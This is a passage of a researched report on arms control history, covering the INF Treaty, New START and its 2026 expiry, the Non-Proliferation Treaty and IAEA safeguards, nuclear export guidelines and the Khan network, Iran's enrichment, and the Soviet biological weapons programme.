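The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned all American and Soviet missiles launched from the ground with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, whether they carried nuclear or conventional warheads. By June 1991 the two sides had destroyed 2,692 missiles:

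| | Missiles destroyed |
|---|---|
| Soviet Union | 1,846 |
| United States | 846 |

A complete ban is simpler to verify than a ceiling because finding a single banned missile proves a violation, much as any national uranium mine would have been a violation under the Acheson-Lilienthal plan. Inspectors watched missiles being crushed, burned and blown up, and visited bases at short notice. For 13 years, American inspectors also lived beside a missile factory at Votkinsk in Russia and checked what left it, while Soviet and then Russian inspectors did the same in Utah.

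Both countries gave up weapons that they had recently paid for and deployed. Mikhail Gorbachev also gave up the Oka, a short-range missile that his generals insisted did not reach the 500-kilometre threshold. The treaty could not have happened if arms makers and armed services always got their way. Arms makers could still build missiles launched from ships, submarines or aircraft, because the treaty did not cover them. It also did not require anyone to destroy warheads, and each side could remove the nuclear part before scrapping the missile.

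In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a cruise missile banned by the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty. It later identified the missile as the 9M729. Russia denied that the missile's range broke the treaty, and complained that American missile-defence launchers in Romania could fire cruise missiles. China had never joined the treaty and had built a large force of missiles that the treaty would have banned. President Trump cited both Russia and China when he announced in 2018 that the United States would withdraw, and the treaty ended on 2 August 2019. Sixteen days later the United States tested a ground-launched cruise missile.

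Fear of rivals seems to have mattered more here than arms makers' interests. Russian leaders had complained for years that their neighbours could have such missiles while they could not, and American commanders made the same complaint about China. The treaty bound only two states, so it could not limit the missiles of others. Its inspections had also ended in 2001, before the disputed tests.

### How much the treaties reduced the stockpiles

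The number of nuclear warheads in the world fell 83%, from a peak of about 70,300 in 1986 to 12,187 at the start of 2026, according to the regularly updated *Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025). Officials often credit arms control for the fall, but Kristensen and colleagues point out that the great majority of it came in the 1990s.

The end of the Cold War appears to have reduced warhead numbers more than the treaties did. The American stockpile fell from 22,217 warheads in 1989 to 10,979 in September 1994, according to government figures, but START I did not enter into force until that December. Much of the reduction followed President George H. W. Bush's announcement in September 1991 that the United States would withdraw most short-range nuclear weapons from overseas bases and ships. Gorbachev announced similar cuts eight days later. The two countries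 made these cuts without a treaty or inspections.

The treaties still deserve some credit. Bush made his announcement two months after signing START I, when both governments already expected smaller forces. The treaties also made strategic cuts harder to reverse, because each side had to destroy silos, submarines and bombers while the other watched. Informal promises are easier to drop, and Kristensen and Korda regard the nuclear cruise missile the US Navy is now developing for its submarines as a direct violation of a 1992 American pledge.

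The total is still falling, but only because Russia and the United States are dismantling warheads that they retired earlier. The stockpiles available for use are growing again:

| January 2026 | Warheads | Change in a year |
|---|---|---|
| In military stockpiles | about 9,745 | up about 130 |
| Of these, on missiles or at bomber bases | about 4,012 | up about 100 |
| China's stockpile | about 620 | up about 20 |

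The number of usable warheads in the world rose for the ninth year running in 2025, according to the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *World Divided over Nuclear Weapons as Arsenals Grow* (2026), though part of the increase comes from a new assessment of Russian forces rather than from new weapons. New START was in force throughout those nine years. It limited what two countries deployed, but did not cover warheads in storage, short-range weapons or any other nuclear power.

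### How New START worked

Barack Obama and Dmitry Medvedev signed New START in 2010. It entered into force on 5 February 2011 and gave each side seven years to get down to:

- 1,550 deployed strategic warheads;
- 700 deployed missiles and bombers;
- 800 launchers and bombers in total, deployed or not.

The last limit made it harder to keep spare launchers and expand quickly.

Under New START, each warhead on a deployed missile counted as one warhead, and so did each deployed bomber, although a B-52 can carry up to 20 nuclear cruise missiles. Analysts who count the weapons stored at bomber bases therefore get higher deployed totals, 1,670 for the United States and 1,796 for Russia, but these do not imply a breach. The rule favoured bombers because they are slow and governments can recall them, which makes them poor weapons for a surprise attack.

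Each side could carry out 18 inspections a year. The two sides also exchanged data twice a year and told each other when they moved or converted missiles. On some inspections, the inspectors chose one missile at a base, and their hosts opened it and showed them the warheads under a cover that hid the design but not the number. The hosts did not know in advance which missile the inspectors would choose, so if they declared three warheads on a missile that carried four, they risked being caught. The inspections gave each side a way to verify the number of warheads on a missile, which the SALT negotiators had been unable to achieve.

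To comply with New START, the US Navy sealed four of the 24 missile tubes on each of its 14 ballistic missile submarines, and the Air Force removed the nuclear equipment from dozens of B-52s. Russia complained that the United States could reverse both changes, according to The War Zone's *What The Sunset Of Key U.S.-Russia Nuclear Deal Could Mean*.

### The price of ratification

Obama needed 67 votes in the Senate for New START. Jon Kyl, who had organised the defeat of the test ban treaty in 1999, led the Republicans who wanted more money for nuclear weapons first. The administration promised about $85 billion over ten years for the warhead laboratories and factories, and more than $100 billion for missiles, submarines and bombers. In December 2010 the Senate approved the treaty by 71 votes to 26. Kyl voted against it, but 13 Republicans voted in favour, including Lamar Alexander of Tennessee,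 whose state has the plant that makes uranium parts for warheads. Alexander cited the $85 billion plan when he announced his support.

The bargain resembles those of 1963 and 1993, but it had a worse flaw in that it set an end date for the limit but not for the programmes. New START could last 15 years at most, while the Air Force expects the Sentinel missile to serve into the 2070s. The Congressional Budget Office now estimates that American nuclear forces will cost nearly a trillion dollars from 2025 to 2034, including the cost of operating existing forces.

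Only part of that spending should be attributed to the treaty, because the submarines and missiles were ageing and any president would probably have replaced most of them. The promise mainly made it harder for later presidents to buy fewer. In the payoff example, compensation worked because the builders received it in return for accepting a limit. When New START expired in February 2026, the limit ended but the real builders kept their programmes.

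### How New START ended

The United States and Russia paused New START inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic, and the inspections never restarted. Biden and Putin extended the treaty in 2021, using the only extension it allowed. In August 2022, six months into its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Russia refused to let American inspectors return.

Putin suspended Russia's participation in New START in February 2023. He wanted the United States to stop supporting Ukraine, and he wanted France and Britain to join any future talks. Russia stopped sharing data, and the United States stopped sharing its own in response. Isachenkov (2023) reported in *Russia stops sharing missile test info with US, opens drills* that a Russian diplomat said in March that Russia had also stopped giving notice of missile tests. Moscow then said it would still announce launches under an older agreement.

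Russia said it would still respect the numerical limits, and it seems to have nearly done so. The State Department found no large-scale activity above them. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* reports that the department thought Russia might have exceeded the warhead limit by a small number during parts of 2024. The United States based that judgement on satellites and other intelligence, without inspectors.

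On 22 September 2025, Putin offered to keep the limits for a year after the treaty expired if the United States did the same. Trump said it sounded "like a good idea" but never formally replied, according to *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* (Liang, 2026). The treaty expired on 5 February 2026. Trump called it "badly negotiated" that day and asked for a new one.

Negotiators in Abu Dhabi had reportedly discussed observing the limits informally for six months. The White House press secretary knew of no such agreement. Six days after New START expired, Russian Foreign Minister Sergey Lavrov told parliament that Russia would stay within the limits as long as the United States did.

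This is a weak guideline, with no inspections and no agreed definitions. In *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026), Jeffrey Lewis expected that American submarines might leave port with more warheads and that the Russians would not know. The two-state example suggests that this matters because the trust each side needs in the other rises from 1 in 18 to 1 in 2 when the chance of detection falls from 9/10 to 1/2.

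The leaders of China, Russia and the United States met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. Xinhua published the full text of their declaration as *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026). In one of its four points, the leaders repeated an older statement that nobody can win a nuclear war and nobody should ever start one, and promised talks on lowering nuclear risks and stopping the spread of nuclear weapons. They did not promise any cuts, set a date for talks or agree to keep the old limits.

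Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association found the declaration weaker than a statement that the same three countries made with Britain and France in 2022, which at least named a world without nuclear weapons as the goal. In Arms Control Today's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), he adds that those five countries have held a formal dialogue on nuclear matters since 2010 without tangible results. The declaration may still be useful because it commits all three leaders to talking for the first time since New START expired. Kommersant had reported in August that Russia and the United States were holding no dialogue on the subject.

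### Industry, China or the presidents

The arms industry had little reason to want New START to end. The United States and Russia had planned their new missiles, submarines and bombers assuming that neither would exceed the treaty's limits, so contractors were already earning money from weapons it allowed. The quickest way to expand after the treaty is to take existing warheads out of storage, which gives contractors little work. Congress provided $62 million in 2025 to reopen submarine tubes, a tiny fraction of the cost of the Sentinel missile. Even reopening the tubes faced significant internal opposition, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

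Some of the builders' allies did try to benefit from the treaty's end. The Air & Space Forces Association's research institute planned to call for at least 200 B-21 bombers, twice the current target, in a paper due the Monday after the treaty expired. This is a sign of pressure for a larger force in future, but not evidence that the same people ended the treaty. Kristensen and Korda include corporate lobbyists among the causes of nuclear modernisation, but think the most important cause may be each state's wish to be certain it could retaliate.

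China's growing arsenal is a stronger explanation, and it is the one the administration gave. Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, called real arms control "impossible" without China. China's stockpile has grown to about 620 warheads, and the US government has projected 1,500 by 2035, close to the number New START allowed each party to deploy. Biden's arms control director had already said in 2024 that the United States might need more deployed warheads if its rivals' arsenals kept growing. *No Extension of the New START Treaty?* (Schneider, 2026) defends the decision to let the treaty lapse and quotes Rubio's warning that the United States could soon face "not one, but two, nuclear peers". China refuses to join talks while the United States and Russia each have more than 5,000 warheads.

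China is a good reason to avoid another long treaty with Russia alone, but not to ignore Putin's offer, which would have lasted a year. Rose Gottemoeller, who negotiated New START for the United States, told senators that accepting the offer would not have harmed any vital step the country was taking to respond to China. It would have spared the United States a Russian build-up at the same time. Trump also told *The New York Times* in January that he would make a deal with Russia without China.

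Rubio's better objection was that Russia had already stopped carrying out the treaty. An informal promise from a government that had turned away inspectors was not worth much. But the United States would have lost little by accepting it, because it could have abandoned the arrangement as soon as it detected Russian cheating.

Sputnik's *New START Treaty Not Extended* (2026), from Russian state media, reports a Russian envoy's view that the United States wanted to use its spare warheads. American officials did mention that capacity in February, but said any expansion would need a presidential order.

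Presidential choice is therefore the best explanation. Putin ended the inspections for reasons connected with Ukraine, and Trump let the numerical limits expire without answering an offer he had praised. The 2021 extension supports this. Trump's first administration had failed to agree on one with Russia, but Biden agreed to five years within about two weeks of taking office, though the arms industry had not changed. The comparison is imperfect because independent researchers had not yet found China's new missile fields in early 2021, and because the treaty did not permit a second extension. But no one had to overcome an arms lobby in 2021, and it is hard to find one that stopped Trump from replying in 2025.

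### Warheads added since the treaty expired

Neither the United States nor Russia had announced an increase in its deployed strategic warheads by early December 2026, and there is no public evidence of one. This is less reassuring than it would have been before 2023, when the two countries still exchanged warhead counts. The latest full count dates from January 2026, just before New START expired.

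Both sides could add many. The Federation of American Scientists estimate the room for expansion as follows:

| | United States | Russia |
|---|---|---|
| Land-based missiles | up to 400 more | about 400 more |
| Submarine missiles | 400 to 500 more, or 800 to 900 at the very most | 200 to 300 more |
| Bombers | up to 800 weapons available to load | hundreds |

Crews could load bombers with nuclear weapons within days or weeks. Submarines would have to return to port in turn, which would take many months, and adding warheads to land-based missiles would take longer. If both countries loaded as many warheads as their missiles and bombers can carry, their deployed arsenals could nearly double.

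Congress has ordered the Pentagon to plan for more warheads on the Minuteman. Elbridge Colby, the under secretary for policy, previewed a review of nuclear strategy in August but did not say whether the deployed strategic force would grow, according to Arms Control Today's *DOD Officials Preview U.S. Tactical Weapons Push* (2026). He said that neither the United States nor China could "absolutely dominate" the other. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. to Embrace Limited Nuclear War in New Guidance* (2026) suggests that this view could remove the justification for a larger strategic force. A congressional aide complained that the view contradicted Trump's wish to make the deterrent "great again".

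The review instead favours more tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield and have shorter ranges and less explosive power. The Senate Armed Services Committee has proposed new air-launched and ground-launched ones, and the Navy plans to have its nuclear cruise missile by 2032. New START would not have limited any of them.

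## The Non-Proliferation Treaty and the guidelines for nuclear exporters

SALT and its successors limited the two largest nuclear arsenals. A separate set of rules tries to keep other countries from getting nuclear weapons. Much of the pressure against these rules came from companies that wanted to sell reactors. Most of these companies did not want their customers to build bombs, but nuclear power is a dual-use technology, meaning it has both civilian and military uses. As the 1946 plan had warned, a plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs, and reactors make plutonium.

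### The bargain of 1968

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) opened for signature in July 1968 and took effect in 1970. Its text, reproduced in the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs' *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. The states that meet this definition are the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. Any other state can join only as a non-nuclear-weapon state.

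| Article | Who it binds | What it says |
|---|---|---|
| I | The five | They may not give anyone nuclear weapons, or help a non-nuclear state to make them |
| II | All other members | They may not make or acquire nuclear weapons |
| III | All other members | They must accept inspection of all their nuclear material |
| III | All exporters | They may sell nuclear material and specialised equipment to non-nuclear states only under inspection |
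| IV | All members | They have a right to civilian nuclear technology, and should share it |
| VI | All members | They must negotiate in good faith to end the arms race and to disarm |
| X | All members | They may leave on three months' notice if "extraordinary events" threaten their supreme interests |

The treaty also protects the civilian nuclear industry. Article III requires that inspections not hamper members' economic or technological development, and Article V promised states without nuclear weapons low-cost nuclear explosions for peaceful purposes, though none ever received one.

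Nearly every country has joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. India, Israel and Pakistan never did, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003, three years before its first nuclear test.

### How inspectors account for nuclear material

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna carries out the inspections, which it calls safeguards. Each non-nuclear member declares its nuclear material, and the inspectors check the declaration much as auditors check a company's books. For each period they calculate

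material unaccounted for = opening stock + additions − removals − closing stock.

Inspectors can easily keep track of the fuel at an ordinary nuclear power station. It arrives in solid assemblies that they can count, and they leave cameras and tamper-evident seals in place between visits.

Plants that handle uranium or plutonium as gas, liquid or powder are much harder to check. The IAEA treats 8 kilograms of plutonium, or highly enriched uranium containing 25 kilograms of uranium-235, as roughly enough for one bomb. If a large plant separates 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year and inspectors' measurements are uncertain by 1%, the uncertainty over a year is 80 kilograms, or ten bombs' worth. If inspectors take stock every month, each count covers about 670 kilograms and the uncertainty falls below 7 kilograms, though a thief could still take a little each time. This is one reason the 1946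 plan called for an international authority to own such plants.

An audit also misses whatever a state does not declare. Iraq belonged to the treaty and received inspectors throughout the 1980s while it secretly worked on enrichment, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) learned how far that work had advanced only after the 1991 Gulf War. In 1997 the IAEA introduced the Additional Protocol, a voluntary agreement that lets inspectors visit undeclared sites and take samples to test for traces of uranium.

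### Nine nuclear states instead of 25

In March 1963 President Kennedy told reporters that a president in the 1970s might face a world in which "15 or 20 or 25 nations" had nuclear weapons. Four nations had them then, and nine have them now: the five nuclear-weapon states the treaty recognizes, plus India, Israel, Pakistan and North Korea.

Kennedy's figure is only a rough basis for comparison, since he was arguing for a test ban and many states that could build a bomb never wanted one. The treaty may also deserve less credit than its supporters give it. A memo published by the Stanton Foundation lists other explanations for why states seek or forgo the bomb, including security, alliances, pressure from great powers, economic interests and national identity. According to the memo, the treaty is irrelevant or marginal in most of these explanations.

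Nicholas Miller, an American political scientist, gives more of the credit to a national law. In the late 1970s Congress began to require sanctions against countries that pursued nuclear weapons or traded in the most sensitive technology without full inspection. *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (Miller, 2014) analyses a worldwide sample of countries from 1950 to 2000, using a new data set of American sanctions, and examines the South Korean and Taiwanese programmes closely. He found that sanctions had failed to halt existing programmes but had deterred states from starting new ones.

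The difference arises because sanctions are imposed only on states that the threat failed to deter. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten states want a bomb and eight of them depend on American trade or protection. If the threat is credible, those eight never begin. The other two go ahead and continue despite sanctions. Sanctions then fail in both cases where they are imposed, although the threat stopped eight of the ten states.

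New nuclear weapons programmes became rarer after the treaty and the export guidelines were in place. According to Nicholas Miller of Brown University, nearly a dozen states began programmes between 1960 and 1980, or about one every two years, but only a couple did so in the three decades or so after that, or about one every fifteen years. Miller also found that the more a state depended on the United States, the more likely it was to abstain. Julia MacDonald, who reviewed his later book in a roundtable at ISSF, a forum for scholars of international security, found its evidence on sanctions convincing.

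But the treaty was gaining members in the same years, and exporters were tightening their rules. States that depend on the United States also tend to have its military protection, so they have less need of a bomb. It is hard to separate the effect of having that protection from the effect of the threat of losing it in the statistics, which is why the individual cases matter.

### Three states that stopped

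After China's first nuclear test alarmed its neighbours in 1964, India, Japan, Taiwan and Australia all began moving towards a bomb, according to Miller, quoted in The Dish's *Our War Against Nuclear War* (2014). American efforts helped to stop all of them except India. Taiwan had signed the treaty in 1968, but its military kept working towards a weapon. Taiwan relied on the United States for arms and reactor fuel, and Washington made it stop work on separating plutonium in the 1970s. In 1988, after a senior Taiwanese nuclear official defected with evidence that the work had continued, Washington made Taiwan shut down its research reactor, even though Taiwan still feared China. In his thesis, *Hegemony and nuclear proliferation*, Miller uses Taiwan and Pakistan to show that a credible threat can stop even an existing programme if the state is dependent and had underestimated the risk of sanctions.

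Military-industrial interests don't always favour the most destructive weapon available. In Sweden, the armed forces helped to end the country's nuclear weapons project. The supreme commander asked for nuclear weapons in 1954, and engineers worked on a design for years. But by the 1960s officers saw that a bomb would compete for money with aircraft and other conventional weapons, and they became less enthusiastic. Public opposition also grew, and Sweden signed the treaty in 1968.

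South Africa's state arms company, Armscor, had built six nuclear bombs and begun a seventh when President F. W. de Klerk decided to end the programme in 1989. Workers dismantled the bombs, South Africa joined the treaty in 1991, and De Klerk revealed the programme to parliament two years later. The Cold War was ending and Cuban troops were leaving Angola, so the threat that had justified the bombs was fading. De Klerk also wanted to end his country's isolation, and critics suspect that the white government did not want to hand nuclear weapons to its successors. The treaty did not cause this disarmament, which came before South Africa joined, but it let the country prove what it had done. Inspectors compared years of operating records with the remaining uranium and found no sign that any was missing.

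The builders did not stop any of these countries from giving up the weapon. Each programme was secret or still small, so few voters, suppliers or legislators supported it, whereas the American missile bases had many supporters.

### Reactor sales and the suppliers' guidelines

On 18 May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device and called the test peaceful. The plutonium came from a research reactor that Canada had supplied in the 1950s and that used heavy water from the United States. India had promised to use the reactor only for peaceful purposes, but no inspectors checked whether it did. India had not joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so the test did not violate it.

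A year later West Germany agreed to sell Brazil up to eight power reactors, along with plants to enrich uranium and extract plutonium from spent fuel. The deal was worth at least $4 billion. Brazil was a military dictatorship and had not joined the treaty. The German reactor maker, Kraftwerk Union, needed foreign orders to keep its factories busy, much like the contractors in Kurth's follow-on imperative. Brazil wanted its own fuel plants partly because the United States had stopped taking new orders for enriched uranium in 1974. Meanwhile, France was arranging to sell plutonium-separation plants to South Korea and Pakistan.

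An exporter that refused such a sale could expect a competitor to take it. Seven exporting countries, including the Soviet Union, therefore began meeting secretly in London in 1975. They became the Nuclear Suppliers Group and published guidelines in 1978. The guidelines have no legal force, and each government applies them through its own export licences. The group now has 48 members and decides by consensus.

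The guidelines centre on a "trigger list" of nuclear material and specially designed equipment, such as reactors, fuel and centrifuges. An earlier committee had drawn up the first trigger list to interpret Article III of the treaty. Exporting a listed item triggers conditions for the buyer, who must promise not to use it for an explosive, accept inspection of it, guard it, and ask the exporter's permission before passing it on. The guidelines also call for restraint in selling enrichment and plutonium-separation technology, even when the buyer accepts inspection.

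The effect on trade was partial. West Germany and France both announced that they would stop selling plutonium-separation plants. South Korea gave up its order under American pressure, and France withdrew from its contract with Pakistan in 1978. West Germany kept its contract with Brazil, although Brazil has completed only one of the eight reactors. Brazil's military also ran a secret enrichment programme alongside the inspected one, until civilian presidents brought the secret programme under control.

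Civilian sales may be less dangerous than these cases suggest. In a later study, Miller accepts that nuclear energy programmes give states more technical ability to build weapons, but finds the link with proliferation overstated. This is because, in Miller's account, such programmes also make a parallel weapons effort easier to detect and sanctions more costly, especially for a country that imports its reactor fuel.

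### How the Khan network got past the list

Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked in the 1970s for a Dutch firm that helped develop centrifuges, the fast-spinning cylinders that enrich uranium. He went home with the designs and a list of suppliers. Pakistan then bought its centrifuges part by part. In 1978, for example, a British firm sold it electronic inverters, which control a centrifuge's speed. The trigger list covered centrifuges but not general-purpose parts such as inverters.

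Khan later became a seller himself, and from the late 1980s his network supplied Iran, North Korea and Libya. By the time of the Libyan order, it used a trading company in Dubai, engineers in Europe and a factory in Malaysia that made centrifuge parts. The factory's owners said they believed the parts were for the oil and gas industry. Neither Malaysia nor the United Arab Emirates belonged to the suppliers' group. In October 2003 American and British intelligence had a German-owned ship diverted to Italy, where officials found parts bound for Libya. Libya gave up its programme that December, and Khan confessed on television in February 2004.

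Profit drove many of the suppliers. The Pakistani state wanted its own bomb because it feared India, but a Swiss engineer or a Dubai trader had no such reason to equip Libya.

The governments tightened the rules after each failure. The suppliers' group added a second list in 1992, covering dual-use items such as special steel and machine tools, and agreed to make major sales only to countries that allow inspection of all their nuclear material. In April 2004 the UN Security Council passed Resolution 1540, which went beyond the group's guidelines by legally obliging every state to control such exports. Many governments still lack the staff to enforce these controls.

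### The exemption for India

The 1992 condition shut India out of most nuclear trade because India would not open its weapons plants to inspectors. In 2005 President George W. Bush and Prime Minister Manmohan Singh agreed to change this. India would separate its civilian plants from its military ones and put 14 of 22 reactors under inspection. The United States would persuade the suppliers' group to exempt India from the condition.

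Several interests pointed the same way:

- Bush's officials wanted a strong India to balance China.
- American companies lobbied Congress, and supporters of the deal spoke of more than $100 billion in nuclear business.
- Arms makers hoped that friendlier relations would bring aircraft orders.
- France and Russia had reactors of their own to sell.

Austria, Ireland and New Zealand resisted India's exemption longest. Any member of the Nuclear Suppliers Group could have blocked it under the consensus rule, but on 6 September 2008, after heavy American pressure, they let it through. India promised to continue its moratorium on nuclear tests, but did not have to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty, stop making bomb material or sign the test ban treaty.

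Strategic aims probably prompted the US-India nuclear deal, and commercial interests helped it win approval. If reactor sales were the main purpose, American companies gained little, since no American-built reactor has started up in India under the deal. Arms makers did better, winning Indian orders worth billions of dollars for transport and patrol aircraft. India's exemption weakened the export rule considerably. Critics argued that imported fuel would free India's own uranium for weapons. China later sold Pakistan more reactors without an exemption, claiming that an older agreement covered the first of them.

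Yet India's effort to escape the guidelines is good evidence that they had worked. Though voluntary, they had kept a large country short of uranium for years, and by 2008 India's power reactors were running at about half capacity as a result.

### Iran after the attacks

Iran, a member of the treaty since 1970, bought its first centrifuge designs from Khan's network. A 2015 agreement limited its uranium enrichment to 3.67%. The United States left that agreement in 2018, while inspectors were still finding Iran in compliance, and Iran later began enriching to 60%, close to the 90% that bomb designers prefer. The American withdrawal also made future agreements harder to reach, because a state has little reason to make concessions if it expects sanctions to continue anyway. Miller (2019) recommends making sanctions relief prompt and meaningful once a state agrees to a bargain.

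By June 2025 Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, according to Liechtenstein (2026), in *Monitoring cannot proceed while under threat, Iran tells UN nuclear agency*. That contains about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, enough for between ten and eleven bombs at the IAEA's figure of 25 kilograms per bomb. Rafael Grossi, the agency's head, estimated that Iran could make up to ten bombs if it enriched the material further and chose to build them, but said this did not mean that Iran had one (ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* (2026)).

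On 12 June 2025 Iran told the IAEA about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, and inspectors planned to visit the next day. But Israel's attack began that day, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). The United States joined the attack, and the strikes destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be working. Iran then suspended cooperation with the IAEA. Inspectors had returned to many undamaged sites by November 2025, according to the IAEA (2025), but a second war began on 28 February 2026. Iran and the United States signed a preliminary deal in June, but strikes continued in September.

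The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) normally aims to check highly enriched uranium every month, but it has not seen Iran's since June 2025. It does not know where the new Isfahan plant is. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that in the latest quarter inspectors visited only the undamaged Bushehr power station. The agency therefore cannot conclude that Iran has kept its declared material out of weapons, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. This does not prove that Iran has a bomb programme, and Iran denies having one.

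On 9 September the IAEA's board voted 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, to report Iran to the UN Security Council. The council is unlikely to act, because Russia and China opposed the resolution and can veto any measure (Arms Control Association, *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council*, 2026). According to Xinhua, Iran denies failing to comply and blames the attacks for what others call non-compliance. It has told the IAEA that talks on inspections cannot proceed while the US president threatens more strikes, and has asked for assurances that nobody will misuse what inspectors learn. The four Western powers on the board reply that there is no technical obstacle to a visit.

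Iran's worry about confidentiality is the problem Coe and Vaynman described, that information proving compliance can also guide an attack. The bombing set back Iran's ability to enrich uranium, but it also left the outside world not knowing where the most dangerous material was. Fear on both sides explains this breakdown well enough without pressure from arms makers. In November Iran's security chief repeated that the uranium would not leave the country under any deal (RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country*).

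### The disarmament promise

Disputes over Iran also dominated the treaty's latest Review Conference, which members hold about every five years. After four weeks in New York, its president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, announced on 22 May 2026 that there was no consensus on a final document, the third such failure in a row. The United States insisted on a sentence saying that Iran could never seek nuclear weapons, according to Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026). Iran refused, and objected that the draft no longer condemned the attacks on its inspected sites. The head of Russia's delegation also pointed to Israeli and American actions in an interview with Kommersant.

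Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, says that a single regional issue caused the deadlock, as in 2015 and 2022, and thinks such conferences should not focus on regional disputes. Leaving those disputes out would make agreement easier, but Viet said that more than one part of the text caused difficulties. Khotcholava (2026), in *The fault lines that persist six months on*, also finds divisions over disarmament, proliferation and civilian technology.

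The oldest division is over disarmament. In 1996 the International Court of Justice advised unanimously that Article VI requires states both to begin disarmament negotiations and to conclude them. Thirty years later, the treaty's five nuclear-weapon states are not holding any such negotiations. American and Russian stockpiles fell steeply after the Cold War, but all five states are now modernising their weapons, and China's arsenal is growing. In 2017 other states adopted a separate treaty banning nuclear weapons, but no nuclear-armed state has joined it.

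The export guidelines changed what exporters sold despite having no legal force, while the treaty's binding duty to pursue disarmament has produced no disarmament treaty among the five nuclear-weapon states. That supports Lamberth and Scharre's view that legal status matters little. The guidelines named particular goods, and national licensing laws gave them force at home. They also removed much of the disadvantage of refusing a sale, since an exporter could expect its main competitors to refuse too. Article VI has no numbers, deadline or inspectors, and it calls for five governments to give up weapons that they value highly and that their laboratories and armed services depend on. Those interests help to keep weapons programmes going, but each of the five states also has at least one nuclear-armed rival, and fear of that rival might have been enough to sustain the programmes.

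The non-nuclear states had some leverage until 1995, when the treaty's initial 25-year term ended and its members had to choose between extending it for a fixed period and making it permanent. They made it permanent in return for promises that included a complete ban on nuclear tests, which is still not in force. The non-nuclear states' main remaining threat is to leave, but a state that left would lose its neighbours' confidence that it was not building a bomb.

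## Biological and chemical weapons: one ban without inspection, one with it

Only a few countries can export a nuclear reactor, so those suppliers could do much to limit the trade. Germs and toxic chemicals are harder to control because thousands of ordinary laboratories, breweries and factories have the equipment to produce them. In that respect they resemble AI more than reactors do. Governments have banned both kinds of weapon completely, biological weapons in 1972 and chemical weapons in 1993, but only the chemical weapons ban has inspectors.

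### Nixon's decision and the 1972 convention

In November 1969 President Nixon announced that the United States would destroy its biological weapons and keep only defensive research, such as work on vaccines. His advisers thought germs made poor weapons. Wind and sunlight make their effects hard to predict, and victims take days to fall ill, so a germ attack can't stop an advancing army. The United States could also answer any such attack with nuclear weapons.

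But secret American field trials had shown that biological weapons could kill on a large scale, according to *Biological warfare* in Issues in Science and Technology. The same article finds it plausible that American planners feared poorer countries would acquire germs as a "poor man's atomic bomb". The United States had thousands of nuclear warheads, so it had good reason to want cheap substitutes banned.

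Some of the weapons' builders received new work in return. In 1971 Nixon turned part of Fort Detrick, the army's germ-weapons laboratory in Maryland, into a cancer research centre, and the army kept an institute there for research on defence against such weapons.

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972 and took effect in March 1975. Members may not develop, make or keep germs or toxins in types or quantities that have no peaceful justification. Legality therefore depends on purpose, so a culture of anthrax is lawful if its owner is making vaccine. The American consultants of 1946 had tried to avoid this problem with atomic plants by making it illegal to operate them, whatever the motive. A member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The negotiators could accept this weak arrangement partly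 because many countries saw little military use in the weapons.

### Biopreparat

The Soviet Union was one of the convention's sponsors but expanded its own germ-weapons programme after signing. In the early 1970s it set up Biopreparat, a network of supposedly civilian institutes that also did real medical work. The Military-Industrial Commission, which also coordinated the Soviet missile factories, oversaw the programme.

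The Federation of American Scientists estimates that between 25,000 and 32,000 people worked on germ weapons at the peak of the Soviet programme, in 20 to 30 military and civilian laboratories. They stored at least 20 tons of dried smallpox and designed missile warheads with cooling systems to keep the germs alive during re-entry. Each warhead would have scattered more than a hundred small bombs. Much of what outsiders know comes from former Biopreparat staff, but even Biopreparat's managers lacked the clearance to learn why Soviet leaders had ordered the programme.

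In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat, and no inspector had the right to check. Ten years later Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of the institutes, defected to Britain. According to FAS, he revealed a program ten times larger than British or American intelligence had estimated. Mikhail Gorbachev let British and American experts visit four sites in January 1991, but their hosts kept them out of key areas. Biopreparat's deputy director, Ken Alibek, defected in 1992.

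Russian president Boris Yeltsin admitted early that year that the programme existed, and on 11 April he ordered an end to offensive research. Milton Leitenberg, who had earlier doubted that technology drives weapons decisions, wrote a history of the programme with Raymond Zilinskas in 2012. They concluded that the order was "not obeyed", according to the encyclopedia article *Soviet biological weapons program*.

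Fear explains part of this. Alibek later wrote that he had believed the United States was hiding its own programme until he toured the former American sites in December 1991 and found that it had none. Regular visits might have removed that fear years earlier. But scientists also promoted the programme. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist and vice-president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, persuaded the leadership that genetic engineering could produce new weapons, and military money helped Soviet molecular biology catch up with the West. Military-industrial pressure better explains the programme's last years, because parts of the programme continued after the Cold War had ended and a presidential order had been given to stop.

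### Why the inspection protocol failed

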